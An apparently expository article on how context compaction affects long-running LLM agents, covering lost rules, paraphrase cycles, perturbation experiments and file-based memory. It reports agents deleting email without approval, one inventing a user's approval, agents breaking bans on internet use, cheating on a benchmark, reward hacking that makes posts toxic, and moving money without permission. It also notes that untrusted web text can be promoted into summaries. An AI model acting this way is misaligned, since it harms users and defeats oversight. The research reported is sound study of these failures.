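Once a rule is missing from both the latest summary and the text added since, the model can state it again only by guessing it. Let $x_k$ be the probability that summary $k$ states a rule, $q$ the chance that a stated rule survives the next compaction and $r$ the chance that a missing one returns. Then

$$x_{k+1} = q\,x_k + r\,(1 - x_k).$$

If $r$ is zero, $x_k$ shrinks by the same factor at every step and approaches zero, however good the summarizer is. With $q = 0.9$, about 35 percent of rules would remain after ten compactions and 4 percent after thirty. If $r$ is greater than zero, the share levels off at

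$$\frac{r}{1 - q + r}.$$

With the same summarizer, a one-in-ten chance that a lost rule returns is enough to hold the chance that the rule is present at 50 percent. A harness that attaches the rule to every summary sets both $q$ and $r$ to 1.

In practice, rules do return, as a user can repeat one or the agent can mention it while working. Wang and colleagues tested this with 126 constraints from real GitHub issues, each paired with the record of a coding agent resolving the issue. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5 percent of these constraints, because some agents had restated the constraint late in their work. The same method preserved almost none of the artificially added constraints. The best summarizer preserved 28.6 percent of the GitHub constraints.

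Nothing alerts the agent when compaction drops a rule. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on the design of personal agents, describes compaction errors as silent, compounding and unrecoverable once the original history is gone. Even if the harness keeps the transcript on disk, the agent has no reason to search it for a rule that its context doesn't mention.

### Which instructions go first

Real users also give instructions in the middle of a session, and much of what they ask for soon ends up in the agent's files too. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* examines what happens to these instructions in 44 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, then checked each one against the next summary.

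The summaries preserved 81 percent of the constraints in these sessions, far more than in ConPACT. The two figures aren't really comparable, because these constraints arose from the work itself, while ConPACT's were mostly unrelated to the surrounding text. Many of ConPACT's summarizers were also small models. A second, stricter judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, put the share at about 75 percent.

Summaries omitted 6.2 percent of feature requirements, which specify what to build, but 35.9 percent of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8 percent of scope exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone. The categories are fairly small (14 of 39 process instructions were lost), but the gap between feature requirements and the other two categories appeared with both judges.

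The researchers suggest that a model writes down what it needs to continue the task, and that it needs a prohibition only to continue the task correctly. Anthropic's prompt in ConPACT would encourage this, since it is a request for whatever would help the agent make progress. In the inbox experiment, the agent could make progress without the instruction to wait for approval.

### Do agents break the rules they have lost?

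Omitting a rule from the summary does no harm if the agent never has occasion to break it. On ProgramBench, the researchers looked at 60 runs in which the agent had broken no rule before its first compaction, and counted each rule at each compaction as a separate case. Agents later broke the rule in 23 of the 3,940 cases where the summary had omitted it (0.6 percent) and in 3 of the 1,040 cases where the summary had kept it (0.3 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. All 26 violations were of the ban on using the internet.

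The recorded sessions gave a similar result. Among constraints that became relevant again, agents violated 29 percent (7 of 24) of those the summary had omitted and 19 percent of those it had kept. Compaction can't be the main cause of Claude Opus 4.6's cheating on ProgramBench, since in 10 of the 12 runs where it broke a rule, it did so before the first compaction.

*Governance Decay* (2026) reports a much larger effect. In 1,323 test episodes with models from seven families, the violation rate was zero with the full policy in the context and 30 percent after compaction, reaching 59 percent for some models. Those episodes test whether the agent makes a forbidden tool call, whereas an agent rebuilding a file manager may go hours without needing the internet. The harm from losing a rule seems to depend mostly on how often the work gives the agent a chance to break it.

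### New behavior or a changed input

Compaction changes only an agent's context, but it can make the agent seem to behave differently. For example, an agent may ask for approval before a compaction and delete email without asking afterwards. It is an open question whether the missing instruction caused the difference.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that a task may fail after compaction for unrelated reasons. It recommends revising the compaction policy only when a different representation of the same history could plausibly have changed the agent's decision. The inbox experiment nearly tests this directly. The two sets of continuations used the same model, mailbox and summaries, and differed only by one sentence in the next message. Adding that sentence reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so its absence explains more than half of the 30.

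The other 13 sessions show that restoring the rule doesn't restore the history. If a summary describes the task as deleting spam, it still describes it that way after the user repeats the rule. In one of these sessions, the model generated a statement resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same response. These are serious failures to follow an instruction, but they can be explained by the model predicting tokens from a misleading context.

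ConPACT checks many more cases, though more roughly. After each compaction, Wang and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b a question with two possible answers, only one of which complied with the instruction. The following results are for tool use, with summaries written by the same model using Anthropic's prompt.

| Context | Answers that comply |
|---|---|
| Full history, instruction never given | 46.1% |
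| Full history, instruction in the first message | 65.1% |
| Summary of the history with the instruction | 58.5% |
| Summary with the instruction added after it | 98.3% |

If compaction affects compliance only by keeping or losing the instruction, we can predict the third figure from the others. The summaries kept 18.5 percent of instructions. Assume that the model complies 98.3 percent of the time when the summary contains the instruction and 46.1 percent of the time when it doesn't. The prediction is then

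$$0.185 \times 98.3 + 0.815 \times 46.1 \approx 55.8 \text{ percent},$$

compared with 58.5 percent observed. The same calculation for all twelve combinations of open-weight summarizer, prompt and scenario is off by less than four points in ten cases and by 6.4 points at worst. Compliance after compaction is thus roughly what one would expect from the same predictor with the instruction present in some contexts and absent from others.

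The table also shows that an instruction can become much less effective without any compaction. gpt-oss-120b complied in only 65.1 percent of cases when the full history was in the context and the instruction was at the start. For two smaller models, an instruction 100,000 tokens back raised compliance by less than two points. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* reports a similar decline over much shorter conversations. In 4,416 trials with 12 models, compliance with prohibitions fell from 73 percent at the fifth turn to 33 percent at the sixteenth, while compliance with instructions to do something stayed at 100 percent. The paper's explanation is that each time a model does what an instruction requires, the output stays in the conversation as an example to continue, whereas obeying a prohibition adds no such example.

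An append-only loop therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep following its instructions, and a summary followed by a restated rule can work better than the full history. But an instruction can affect the output only if it is still in the context, however far back.

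## Cycles and drift when a model's output becomes its input

An agent that repeatedly rewrites its own summary can drop a rule from it, but the text as a whole can change too. Over many rounds, the summary may settle into one style, alternate between a few versions or move steadily away from the original. This can happen without any change in the model, because applying a function repeatedly can produce patterns that applying it once doesn't.

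### A cycle that no single call contains

Take a system with three possible states, A, B and C, and a function $f$ with

$$f(A) = B, \qquad f(B) = C, \qquad f(C) = B.$$

Testing single calls to $f$ shows only that A gives B, B gives C, and C gives B. Starting from A and feeding each output back in produces A, B, C, B, C, B and so on. After the first step, the system alternates between B and C forever. This alternation comes from applying $f$ repeatedly, and it is visible in the function that applies $f$ twice, which maps B to B and C to C.

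Language models usually sample their output, so a closer analogy needs randomness. Suppose that from B or C the system follows $f$ nine times out of ten and otherwise jumps to A. The cycle is no longer exact, but over a long run the system still spends about 91 percent of its steps in B and C. Two copies that start in the same state can now end in different states because one jumped to A along the way. An experimenter who disturbs a loop and then finds it in an unexpected state therefore has to rule out that it would have ended up there without the disturbance.

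In a text loop, the state is the context. An append-only loop can never return to an earlier state, because its context grows at every step, although its new output can repeat. A loop that replaces its context can return to an earlier state. If it also always picks the most likely token and gets no outside input, it must eventually do so, because only finitely many contexts fit in the window, and it then repeats the same steps forever. But the number of possible contexts is so large that this argument gives no useful bound on when the repetition starts, so we need experiments to find out whether real loops fall into cycles within a few dozen steps.

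### Trajectories, attractors and basins

The terms for these experiments come from the mathematics of repeated processes. A trajectory is the sequence of states that a process passes through. An attractor is a state, or a cycle of states, that the process settles into from many starting points, and those starting points make up its basin. In the toy map without randomness, the cycle between B and C is the attractor, and all three states are in its basin.

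Two texts are rarely identical word for word, so researchers need some measure of closeness. Most use embeddings. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, defines a cluster as a run of successive texts whose vectors stay close together, apart from brief exceptions. If $e$ stands for the vectors in a cluster $K$, the attractor is their average direction,

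$$a_K = \frac{\sum_{e \in K} e}{\left\lVert \sum_{e \in K} e \right\rVert}.$$

This is weaker than the mathematical notion. It identifies a region where one trajectory stayed for a while, but doesn't show that other starting points lead there or that the loop would return to it after a disturbance.

Embeddings can show whether a loop's texts stay similar, return to an earlier subject or move away from it, but not whether the texts are true, whether an agent still obeys its instructions or what happens inside the network. Two summaries that differ only in the word "not" can have very similar embeddings and lead to opposite actions. The number of clusters also depends partly on how far from a cluster's center a researcher allows a text to lie. One of Tacheny's trajectories had five clusters, two or one, depending on that distance.

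Even when a loop really does return to similar text, feedback may not be the cause. A model given the same prompt forty times will write forty similar texts without any loop. To check for this, Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, included runs without feedback, which generated every step from the starting text instead of from the previous output. The model continued, paraphrased or negated its text in different loops, and only the negating loop returned to similar text more often than the runs without feedback.

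### Paraphrases that alternate

An early design for experiments on repeated rewriting came from research on human culture, in which each person in a chain retells a story to the next. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez and colleagues (2024) built such chains from language models and tracked properties such as toxicity, positivity and length. Biases too small to notice in a single output added up along the chain, so texts that started out different became more alike in these properties. The effect was stronger with open-ended instructions, and stronger for toxicity than for length.

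*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by a different group from the one that ran the inbox experiment. Eight models paraphrased 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds, with each paraphrase serving as the only input to the next round. The wording tended to alternate between phrasings rather than wander through the many ways to say the same thing. In one example about the Senate, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in round 7, "acts as a protection" in round 8 and "serves as a safeguard" again in round 9.

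To measure the pattern, they used edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Let $d$ be this distance scaled to lie between 0 and 1, $T_k$ the text after round $k$ and $M$ the number of rounds. The score is the average similarity between texts two rounds apart,

$$\tau = \frac{1}{M-2} \sum_{k=1}^{M-2} \bigl(1 - d(T_k, T_{k+2})\bigr).$$

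The score equals 1 if every paraphrase is identical to the one two rounds earlier. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83, GPT-4o scored 0.81, and Llama3-70B scored lowest, at 0.60. The cycles are therefore approximate, with each text resembling an earlier one without copying it. A loop that had stopped changing would also score close to 1, so the evidence for alternation is that paraphrases from even rounds resembled one another more than they resembled those from odd rounds.

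The experimental procedure probably made the cycles more regular than they would be in ordinary use. In each round the model produced ten candidates, and the researchers kept the most probable one. When they raised the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random, the texts differed more.

Surprisingly, the alternation persisted when the researchers chose at random among four paraphrasing prompts in each round, and when they switched between GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The quirks of one network can't easily explain why it persisted across models. A harness that gives summarization to a different model therefore won't necessarily break a pattern that repetition has created.

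Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to reversibility. If one sentence is a good paraphrase of another, the reverse is also true. A model that has just turned version 1 into version 2 receives only version 2 in the next round, so nothing in the context marks version 1 as already used. Over the rounds, each text became easier to predict from the one before it, and the earlier text became almost as easy to predict from the later one. The ten candidates also became more alike. Other reversible tasks gave similar scores on longer texts: 0.86 for polishing, 0.83 for clarifying and 0.65 for making informal text formal. Translation scored 0.87, but translating back and forth returns to the original language every second step by design.

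Compaction is much less reversible. Nobody can reconstruct 160,000 tokens of messages from a 3,000-token summary, and new tool results arrive before the next summary. The explanation therefore gives no reason to expect agents to alternate between two summaries. It could apply when an agent compacts again after little has happened and the model mostly rewords its own previous summary.

### Settling down and wandering off

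Tacheny sorts loops into three regimes. In a contractive loop, the text eventually stays within one cluster. In an oscillatory loop, it moves among a few recurring clusters. In an exploratory loop, it keeps moving and never settles.

Tacheny gave DeepSeek-R1 8B, a small open-weight model, two instructions meant to produce different regimes. Both loops started from a sentence about music's power to connect people and ran for 50 steps, with each output replacing the previous text. One instruction was to make the text slightly more natural while keeping exactly the same meaning. The other was to summarize the text in one sentence and then write an abstract negation of its main idea.

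| | Rewriting | Summarizing and negating |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous text | mostly 0.82 to 0.95 | mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Similarity to the first text | about 0.75 | mostly below 0.2 |
| Clusters, at three settings | 5, 2 and 1 | none |

The scores run from 0 to 1, and Tacheny calibrated them against human judgments of similarity. The rewriting loop drifted a moderate distance from the original sentence and then stayed close to that point. The negating loop did not settle within 50 steps. Changing the instruction was enough to switch between these patterns, but one trajectory per instruction is too few to establish how reliably this happens.

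Tacheny observed no oscillation, but the detection method would have missed the kind in the toy map. It counts texts as a cluster only if successive texts are similar. If a loop alternated between a claim and its opposite, no two successive texts would be similar, so the method would classify the loop as exploratory even if it returned to the same two sentences each time. It would classify an alternation between two close paraphrases as contractive. The method can find oscillation only if the loop stays in each region for several steps.

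This may help explain a conflict with Kaplanski's results. Kaplanski gave GPT-4o-mini almost the same instruction, to summarize the text in one sentence and return the opposite, and ran the loop 1,350 times. This loop was the most repetitive in the study. The texts kept much of their original subject but settled into a fixed template. Kaplanski compared texts that were more than three steps apart, so alternation counted as repetition. The two studies also used different models, so measurement alone doesn't explain the conflict.

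### Convergence when nothing is discarded

The loops so far replace their text at every step, but convergence also occurs in conversations that keep all of it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes conversations between two copies of the model without a set task. Nearly all of them turned to consciousness and the nature of the models' own existence. Most then moved on to gratitude, cosmic unity and spiritual language, sometimes ending in strings of emoji or almost empty messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had not deliberately trained the model to behave this way. The pattern also appeared within 50 turns in about 13 percent of test conversations in which the model had a specific task or role.

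The conversations plausibly converged because every warm or mystical message stayed in the context and made another one more likely. A loss of earlier text can't explain the convergence, since the conversations ran for only a few dozen turns and involved no compaction. Replacing the conversation with a summary such as "the two participants discussed consciousness" might have weakened the effect, but it could just as easily have kept the participants on that theme.

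Kaplanski found a similar but less striking pattern when GPT-4o-mini repeatedly continued a growing text. The results converged on a few styles, including sentimental narrative, policy exposition and technical tutorials, but much less on subject. A simple classifier given the text at step 10 predicted with 73 percent accuracy which of 12 clusters a run would end in, even for kinds of starting text that were absent from the classifier's training data. The loop began dropping its oldest text only at about step 20.

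### One model under different rules for updating the context

Kaplanski's study is the most direct attempt to separate the model from the rule that builds its next input. Let $X_t$ be the context at step $t$ and $Y_t$ the model's output. Then

$$Y_t \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid X_t), \qquad X_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \operatorname{clip}(X_t\,Y_t) & \text{append} \\ \operatorname{clip}(Y_t) & \text{replace,} \end{cases}$$

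where "clip" removes text from the beginning once the context exceeds 12,000 characters, or about 3,000 tokens. The instruction, which was the same at every step, is left out of the notation. In the perturbation experiments, each loop ran for 30 steps, and at step 15 the experimenter replaced the model's output with a passage of foreign text. Afterwards Kaplanski embedded the last 4,000 characters of each context and sorted the results into 12 clusters.

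The instruction in the append loops was to continue a text, while in the replace loops it was to paraphrase or to summarize and negate. A difference between their results could therefore come from the instruction, the update rule, or both. Only the two versions of the append loop differed in memory alone, one with the 12,000-character limit and the other with a limit high enough to keep the full history.

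#### Runs that diverge without any disturbance

Pairs of undisturbed append runs that started from the same text and differed only in random sampling ended in different clusters 34.7 percent of the time. When the experimenter inserted 400 tokens from another run of the same kind into one run of a pair, the two ended in different clusters 67 percent of the time. The insertion accounts for only about 32 percentage points of that figure, and random sampling accounts for the rest.

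The effect also depended on what was inserted. In a smaller test with 50 runs per condition, runs ended in a different cluster 54 percent of the time after text from another run was inserted, 24 percent after an unrelated paragraph and 18 percent after a string of random words. The last two figures are below the rate at which undisturbed runs diverged in the main experiment.

A loop in which a curious speaker and a helpful speaker took turns also appended its text, but it was much easier to move. The unrelated paragraph changed its final cluster in 76 percent of runs. A loop's stability depends on its instructions and its division into speakers as well as its update rule.

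#### Clipped memory and full history

A run can end in a different cluster from its partner even if the insertion didn't move it. So Kaplanski also counted durable departures, in which the run changed cluster at the moment of insertion and was outside its original cluster at the last step. A stricter count included only runs that ended in the cluster they had first jumped to.

| Inserted tokens | Memory | Jumped at insertion | Durable departure | Same new cluster at the end |
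|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Clipped | 34.5% | 36% | 16% |
| 400 | Full history | 68% | 53% | 29% |
| 1,000 | Full history | 90% | 69% | 41% |
| 1,500 | Full history | 94% | 79% | 51% |
| 3,000 | Full history | 96% | 78% | 41% |

With full history, durable departures leveled off at 75 to 80 percent once the dose reached about 1,500 tokens. The clipped loop received at most 400 tokens, so its 36 percent should be compared with the 53 percent for full history at an equal dose.

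Kaplanski attributes the gap to forgetting, arguing that the limit pushes the inserted text out of the context within 10 to 15 steps and the loop then drifts back to its usual behavior. The paper's own numbers make this doubtful for the 400-token dose, which is about 1,600 characters long. The context held about 10,000 characters by step 15, so each step adds about 670, and the remaining 14 steps add about 9,400. The inserted text and everything after it therefore total about 11,000 characters, which fits under the limit. By the last step, the clipped loop has lost only text from before the insertion.

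The full-history loop also jumped about twice as often as the clipped loop, though the two should have jumped equally often. At step 15 the context was still below 12,000 characters, even with the insertion, so the limit had not yet removed anything. The rates probably differ because Kaplanski fitted the clusters separately for the two experiments, so the boundaries fell in different places. Something similar must explain why durable departures outnumber jumps in the first row of the table, which is impossible by definition. In the detailed breakdown for the clipped loop, 69 of 200 runs jumped and 13 of those returned to their original cluster, leaving 56 durable departures, or 28 percent.

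Among the runs that jumped, about 81 percent with clipped memory (56 of 69) and about 78 percent with full history (53 of 68) ended outside their original cluster. The study therefore provides little evidence that a longer memory makes a departure more durable at this dose. The effect may well exist at larger doses. A clipped loop would lose more than half of a 1,500-token insertion (about 6,000 characters) by the last step, but Kaplanski didn't run that test.

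The stricter count depends heavily on the clustering. For the clipped loop at 400 tokens, it was 16 percent with 12 clusters, 10 percent with four and 39.5 percent with a method that sets the number of clusters automatically. The count also fell from 51 percent at 1,500 tokens to 32 percent at 2,000 before rising again. This dip shrank by 73 percent when Kaplanski continued the runs for another 50 steps, which weakens the evidence that larger insertions can be less effective. When the longer runs ended, about half of those with a 1,500-token insertion were still in the cluster they had jumped to, so some displacements last.

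#### Overwriting the state or showing a text once

In a replace loop, the latest output is the entire next context. When the experimenter substitutes foreign text for that output, the loop effectively restarts from the new text, whatever the model would have done. Any foreign text, even random words, led to a different final cluster in 94 to 100 percent of runs, but because of this restart, the result doesn't show that replace loops have almost no resistance, as it first seemed to.

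To separate the two effects, Kaplanski added a condition in which the foreign text appeared in the input for only one call. The model's output from that call went into the next context as usual. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a different cluster from their undisturbed partners, with 50 runs per condition.

| Loop | Inserted tokens | Foreign text replaces the output | Foreign text appears in one call |
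|---|---|---|---|
| Append, continue | 80 | 54% | 40% |
| Append, continue | 200 | 70% | 36% |
| Replace, paraphrase | 80 | 92% | 32% |
| Replace, paraphrase | 200 | 98% | 18% |
| Replace, summarize and negate | 80 | 90% | 18% |
| Replace, summarize and negate | 200 | 92% | 12% |

Most of the apparent fragility of replace loops comes from the overwriting. When the model only read the foreign text once, these loops moved less often than the append loop. An append loop keeps the output from that call, including any trace of the foreign text, while a replace loop soon rewrites that output and seems to gradually remove the trace. With so few runs, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

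Compaction is a fairly close parallel. Suppose an agent reads a web page that contains a false claim. If the model leaves the claim out of its next summary, the page stays in the input for a while and then disappears, much like the text in the last column. If the model includes the claim, all later calls start from a state that contains it, and the original page is no longer there to check it against. Kaplanski warns that a harness can fail in this way by promoting untrusted text into its replacement context. The parallel is incomplete because many harnesses also restore the system prompt and keep recent messages, so the summary is seldom the whole context.

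#### How far the results reach

Kaplanski is the study's only author. Nearly all the numbers come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was well behind the frontier by 2026. The broad differences between kinds of loop also appeared with GPT-4.1-nano, another small OpenAI model, but Kaplanski didn't use it to repeat the one-call test or the comparison of clipped and full memory. The main experiment used only five families of starting text, which responded quite differently. The dose at which half the runs diverged from their partners was about 40 tokens, with a 95 percent interval from 8.5 to 242.

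The loops also had no task. A coding agent might move to a different text cluster because it has made progress, such as finishing the tests and starting the documentation, or it might stay in the same cluster while repeating a failed repair. Applying the method to agents would require replacing the clusters with outcomes such as the files changed, the tests passed or the rules broken. Kaplanski suggests such measures but doesn't test them.

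### Feedback through the outside world

An agent's output can also return to it after changing something outside the context. Let $w_t$ be the state of the outside world, such as a website or a bank account. The model's output changes it, and a later tool call brings part of it back:

$$w_{t+1} = G(w_t, Y_t), \qquad o_{t+1} = O(w_{t+1}),$$

where $G$ describes how the world responds and $O$ what the tool returns. The loop now runs through both the context and the world.

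*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes what can go wrong in such loops. In one example, an agent tries to increase engagement on social media by retrieving its earlier posts, along with how well they did, and writing new ones to do better. Over several rounds the posts become more engaging but also more toxic, although nobody asked for toxicity. In another example, an agent has to pay a bill, gets an error because the account balance is too low, and then moves money from a different account without permission. The harmful step comes after the error message, so a test that scores only the agent's first response would miss it.

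A later study, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), found a related effect in a loop that didn't interact with the outside world. One language model revised an essay while another graded it and gave feedback. The grades rose over the rounds, but human readers didn't think the essays had improved as much. The amount of context the writer and grader shared affected how far the grades diverged from the human judgments. This suggests that what a harness puts into the context can influence such loops even if the harness never writes a summary.

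Neither effect requires compaction, and compaction doesn't necessarily stop them. If a harness removes the old posts from an agent's context, they are still on the website, and the next search can bring them back. A summary can also omit an action whose effects remain. Suppose an agent changes a setting to get past an error, and the summary leaves out the change. A later call may return the new setting with nothing in the context to show that the agent changed it, so the model might treat it as the user's choice. This case is hypothetical, but summaries often omit such details.

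### What depends on discarding or rewriting text

Several of these patterns occur in any feedback loop, so compaction isn't necessarily the cause when one appears in a compacting agent. Conversations can converge on a theme even when every message stays in context, and undisturbed runs can drift apart through sampling alone. Agents can escalate in response to outside results. Ordinary generation within one context sometimes gets stuck in repetition, a problem researchers described well before compacting agents existed.

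Other patterns depend on what the harness removes. An append-only loop can't return exactly to an earlier context. The loss of rules compounds only if the original statement of the rule disappears. Paraphrase cycles probably depend on removal too, since it leaves the model with no record of the versions it has already used. A small pilot in Kaplanski's study weakly supports this. When the model paraphrased its text but the harness kept the earlier versions, the loop counted as contractive rather than as a two-step cycle. The evidence is weak because the pilot didn't meet the study's own criteria for an attractor.

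None of these experiments isolates the effect of summarization. The paraphrasing and rewriting loops replace a text with another of similar length and add no new material. The two loops that summarize also negate, so their behavior can't be attributed to summarizing. Clipping discards old text without rewriting it. Kaplanski lists summary replacement among the memory rules to test in future, along with a full transcript, a sliding window and a window with pinned instructions.

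Such a test would give one model the same tasks and tools under each rule, with contexts of similar length. It would include several undisturbed runs of each task to measure how far they diverge by chance. It would also need two summarizing conditions. In the first, the model would rewrite its previous summary each time, and in the second, it would summarize the stored transcript afresh. If only the first condition drifted toward a common style or a distorted version of the task, the repeated rewriting would be the likely cause. If both drifted equally, the more likely cause would be summarizing itself or the model's general tendencies.

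## Files outside the context and performance on long tasks

Most of the loops in those experiments had no state apart from their text. A coding agent also has a directory of files, which compaction doesn't change. If an agent has written half a program when its context fills up, that code is still on disk afterwards, and the summary only has to include enough information for the model to find it again.

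### How an agent reads its state back

Suppose an agent is rebuilding a file manager and has written 30,000 tokens of source code when the harness compacts its context. The summary might read: "The rewrite is in src/. 12 of 40 tests fail. Plan and open problems are in NOTES.md." The model next outputs a call that prints NOTES.md, followed by calls that run the tests and open the source file where the first failure occurred. The harness adds each result to the context as ordinary text, and the model continues from there. A summary of about thirty tokens is enough to give the agent access to all 30,000 tokens of code, because the length of a file's name doesn't depend on the size of the file.

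The agent saves its source code anyway, since the code is the work. Notes are useful for what the code doesn't show, such as which approaches failed and why, but only if the model wrote them before the compaction. Test results hardly need storing, because the agent can rerun the tests, and saved results may be out of date after the next edit.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) explains the benefit of such files with an idea from the psychologist Donald Norman. A shopping list makes shopping easier without enlarging anyone's memory, because shoppers only have to recognize what to buy on the list rather than recall it. Similarly, access to files leaves the network unchanged but gives it an easier task, since the model can pick the right file from a directory listing instead of having to reproduce a function from a summary.

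A language model with a memory it can read and write is Turing-complete in principle, but in practice the memory helps only with information that someone has written down and the agent then looks up.

### Benchmarks that leave the work on disk

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, the study that followed rules through many compactions, also measured the agents' task performance. Raising the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens reduced the average number of compactions per run to between 0.7 and 2 for all three main models. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have million-token windows, hardly changed, but those of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, changed more. On PaperBench, where agents replicate machine-learning papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above but only 0.38 at 160,000.

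No other strategy did better than ordinary self-summarization. Clearing old tool output made little difference on PaperBench. Removing the model's reasoning before summarizing cut GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 but didn't lower the scores of GPT-5.3-Codex or Claude Opus 4.6. When the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4 again fell to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to 0.18, while Claude Opus 4.6's score didn't measurably drop.

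In another variant, the harness saved the complete history to disk before each compaction and included its location in the summary. The scores didn't improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell to about 0.24. Perhaps the old transcript was of little use because the agents already had the valuable parts in their own files. Finding one decision in a raw log of 160,000 tokens is also hard, and reading much of the log would fill the new context.

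These tests are small. The researchers used three of PaperBench's 20 papers, two programs from ProgramBench and six combinations of model and target from PostTrainBench, with two runs for each task and setting. A PaperBench score for one model at one threshold is therefore based on at most six runs, excluding any that ended without a valid submission. The tests could easily have missed a moderate effect on Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The PostTrainBench results varied too much to support any conclusion.

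*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* attributes the good scores to the kind of task. The objective is fixed, no user adds anything, and progress stays on disk, so an agent can recover most of what it needs by rereading its files. ProgramBench fits this explanation well. Almost all of the agent's state there is in files, and even GPT-5.3-Codex did about equally well at every threshold.

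But agents on PaperBench have files too, so the files can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.3-Codex's scores declined from about eight compactions onward, while GPT-5.4's held up even after 16 or more. GPT-5.4 may write better summaries or have had more training in continuing from them, but the data can't distinguish these possibilities.

### Keeping a long input in a variable

Sometimes the long text is the user's input, such as a large codebase or a collection of documents. If the input is longer than the window, a harness that puts it in the context has to compact the first part before the model has received the rest. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, avoid this by never putting the whole input in the context. Their harness stores it as a variable in a Python session and then does the following:

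1. Give the model a short description of the variable, including its length, its first few characters and how to access it.
2. Call the model, which generates Python code.
3. Run the code. It can search the variable, cut it into pieces, call a language model on any of them and store the answers in new variables.
4. Add the code and a shortened version of whatever it printed to the context.
5. If the code has set a variable named Final, return its value as the answer. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

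A summarizer has to leave out details before it is clear which ones will matter. Here the full input stays available, and the model's code fetches pieces as they become relevant. The answer can also be longer than the context window because it is stored in a variable. The number of rounds is still limited, since the code and the shortened printouts accumulate in the context. If each round adds 2,000 tokens, the main model's 272,000-token window has room for at most 136 rounds, but the code from a single round can call a model thousands of times.

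An ordinary coding agent can also search a long input if the harness puts it in a file. Many such agents can start subagents, but the model has to write out each request separately, which is impractical for a thousand requests. A recursive language model can make them all by writing a two-line loop.

The table gives scores out of 100 with GPT-5 as the main model. In the last row, the code called the smaller GPT-5-mini.

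| Method | Questions about code (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus (6 to 11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Input in a variable, no model calls from code | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Input in a variable, model calls from code | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

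The questions in BrowseComp-Plus depend on a few documents out of 1,000. Once the documents were in a file, OpenCode did slightly better than the recursive method, so the advantage over compaction seems to come from keeping the input outside the context. The comparison somewhat disadvantages compaction, because GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model than GPT-5, wrote the summaries to save money. But *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* reports that Zhang and colleagues found GPT-5's summaries worked about equally well on this task.

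The two OOLONG tasks depend on nearly every line of the input. In OOLONG, the model has to group the entries of a long list by meaning and combine the results. In OOLONG-Pairs, it has to find all pairs of entries that meet some condition. A list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs, far too many for a model to go through in writing. A program can have a model label each entry, then compare the labels itself in less than a second.

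*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* contrasts the compaction agent's score of 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus with its 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs to show that compaction suits some tasks much better than others. The OOLONG-Pairs score is poor evidence for this, because the task was too hard for GPT-5 even without compaction. The 32,000-token input would fit into GPT-5's window eight times over, and GPT-5 also scored 0.1 with the full text in its context.

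Model calls from code don't always help. With Qwen3-Coder as the main model, the score on questions about code was 66.0 without them and 56.0 with them. Zhang and colleagues also tried deeper recursion, in which the called models can run code and make further calls. This raised GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs to 76.0 but lowered Qwen3-Coder's scores on three of the four tasks. Qwen3-Coder often wrote code with syntax errors, and each extra level gave it more chances to make them.

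### Deleting text without rewriting it

If an agent's files contain its work, the harness may not need a summary. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that only deletes text. When the context reaches its limit, the code keeps the system prompt, the task description and the most recent turns in full. From the other text added since the last compaction, it keeps the first 300 characters of each piece of reasoning, a short form of each tool call and any tool result of 500 characters or fewer. It deletes longer results, which the agent can often get back by repeating the call.

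The method also deletes whatever the previous compaction had kept. As before, let $S_k$ be the state after compaction $k$ and $N_k$ the text that accumulated before it. If $C$ stands for summarizing, $D$ for the deletion rule and $S_0$ for the system prompt and task description, then, leaving aside the recent turns,

$$\text{summarizing: } S_k = C(S_{k-1}N_k) \qquad \text{CliffCompaction: } S_k = S_0\,D(N_k).$$

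The deletion rule never processes the same text twice, so errors can't build up from one compaction to the next as they can in summaries of summaries. However, a detail disappears completely at the second compaction unless the agent has repeated it or saved it in a file. Nguyen and colleagues accept this loss because they consider a mostly correct summary more dangerous than an obvious gap. With such a summary in its context, the model tends to carry on without reopening the files, so errors in the summary go uncorrected.

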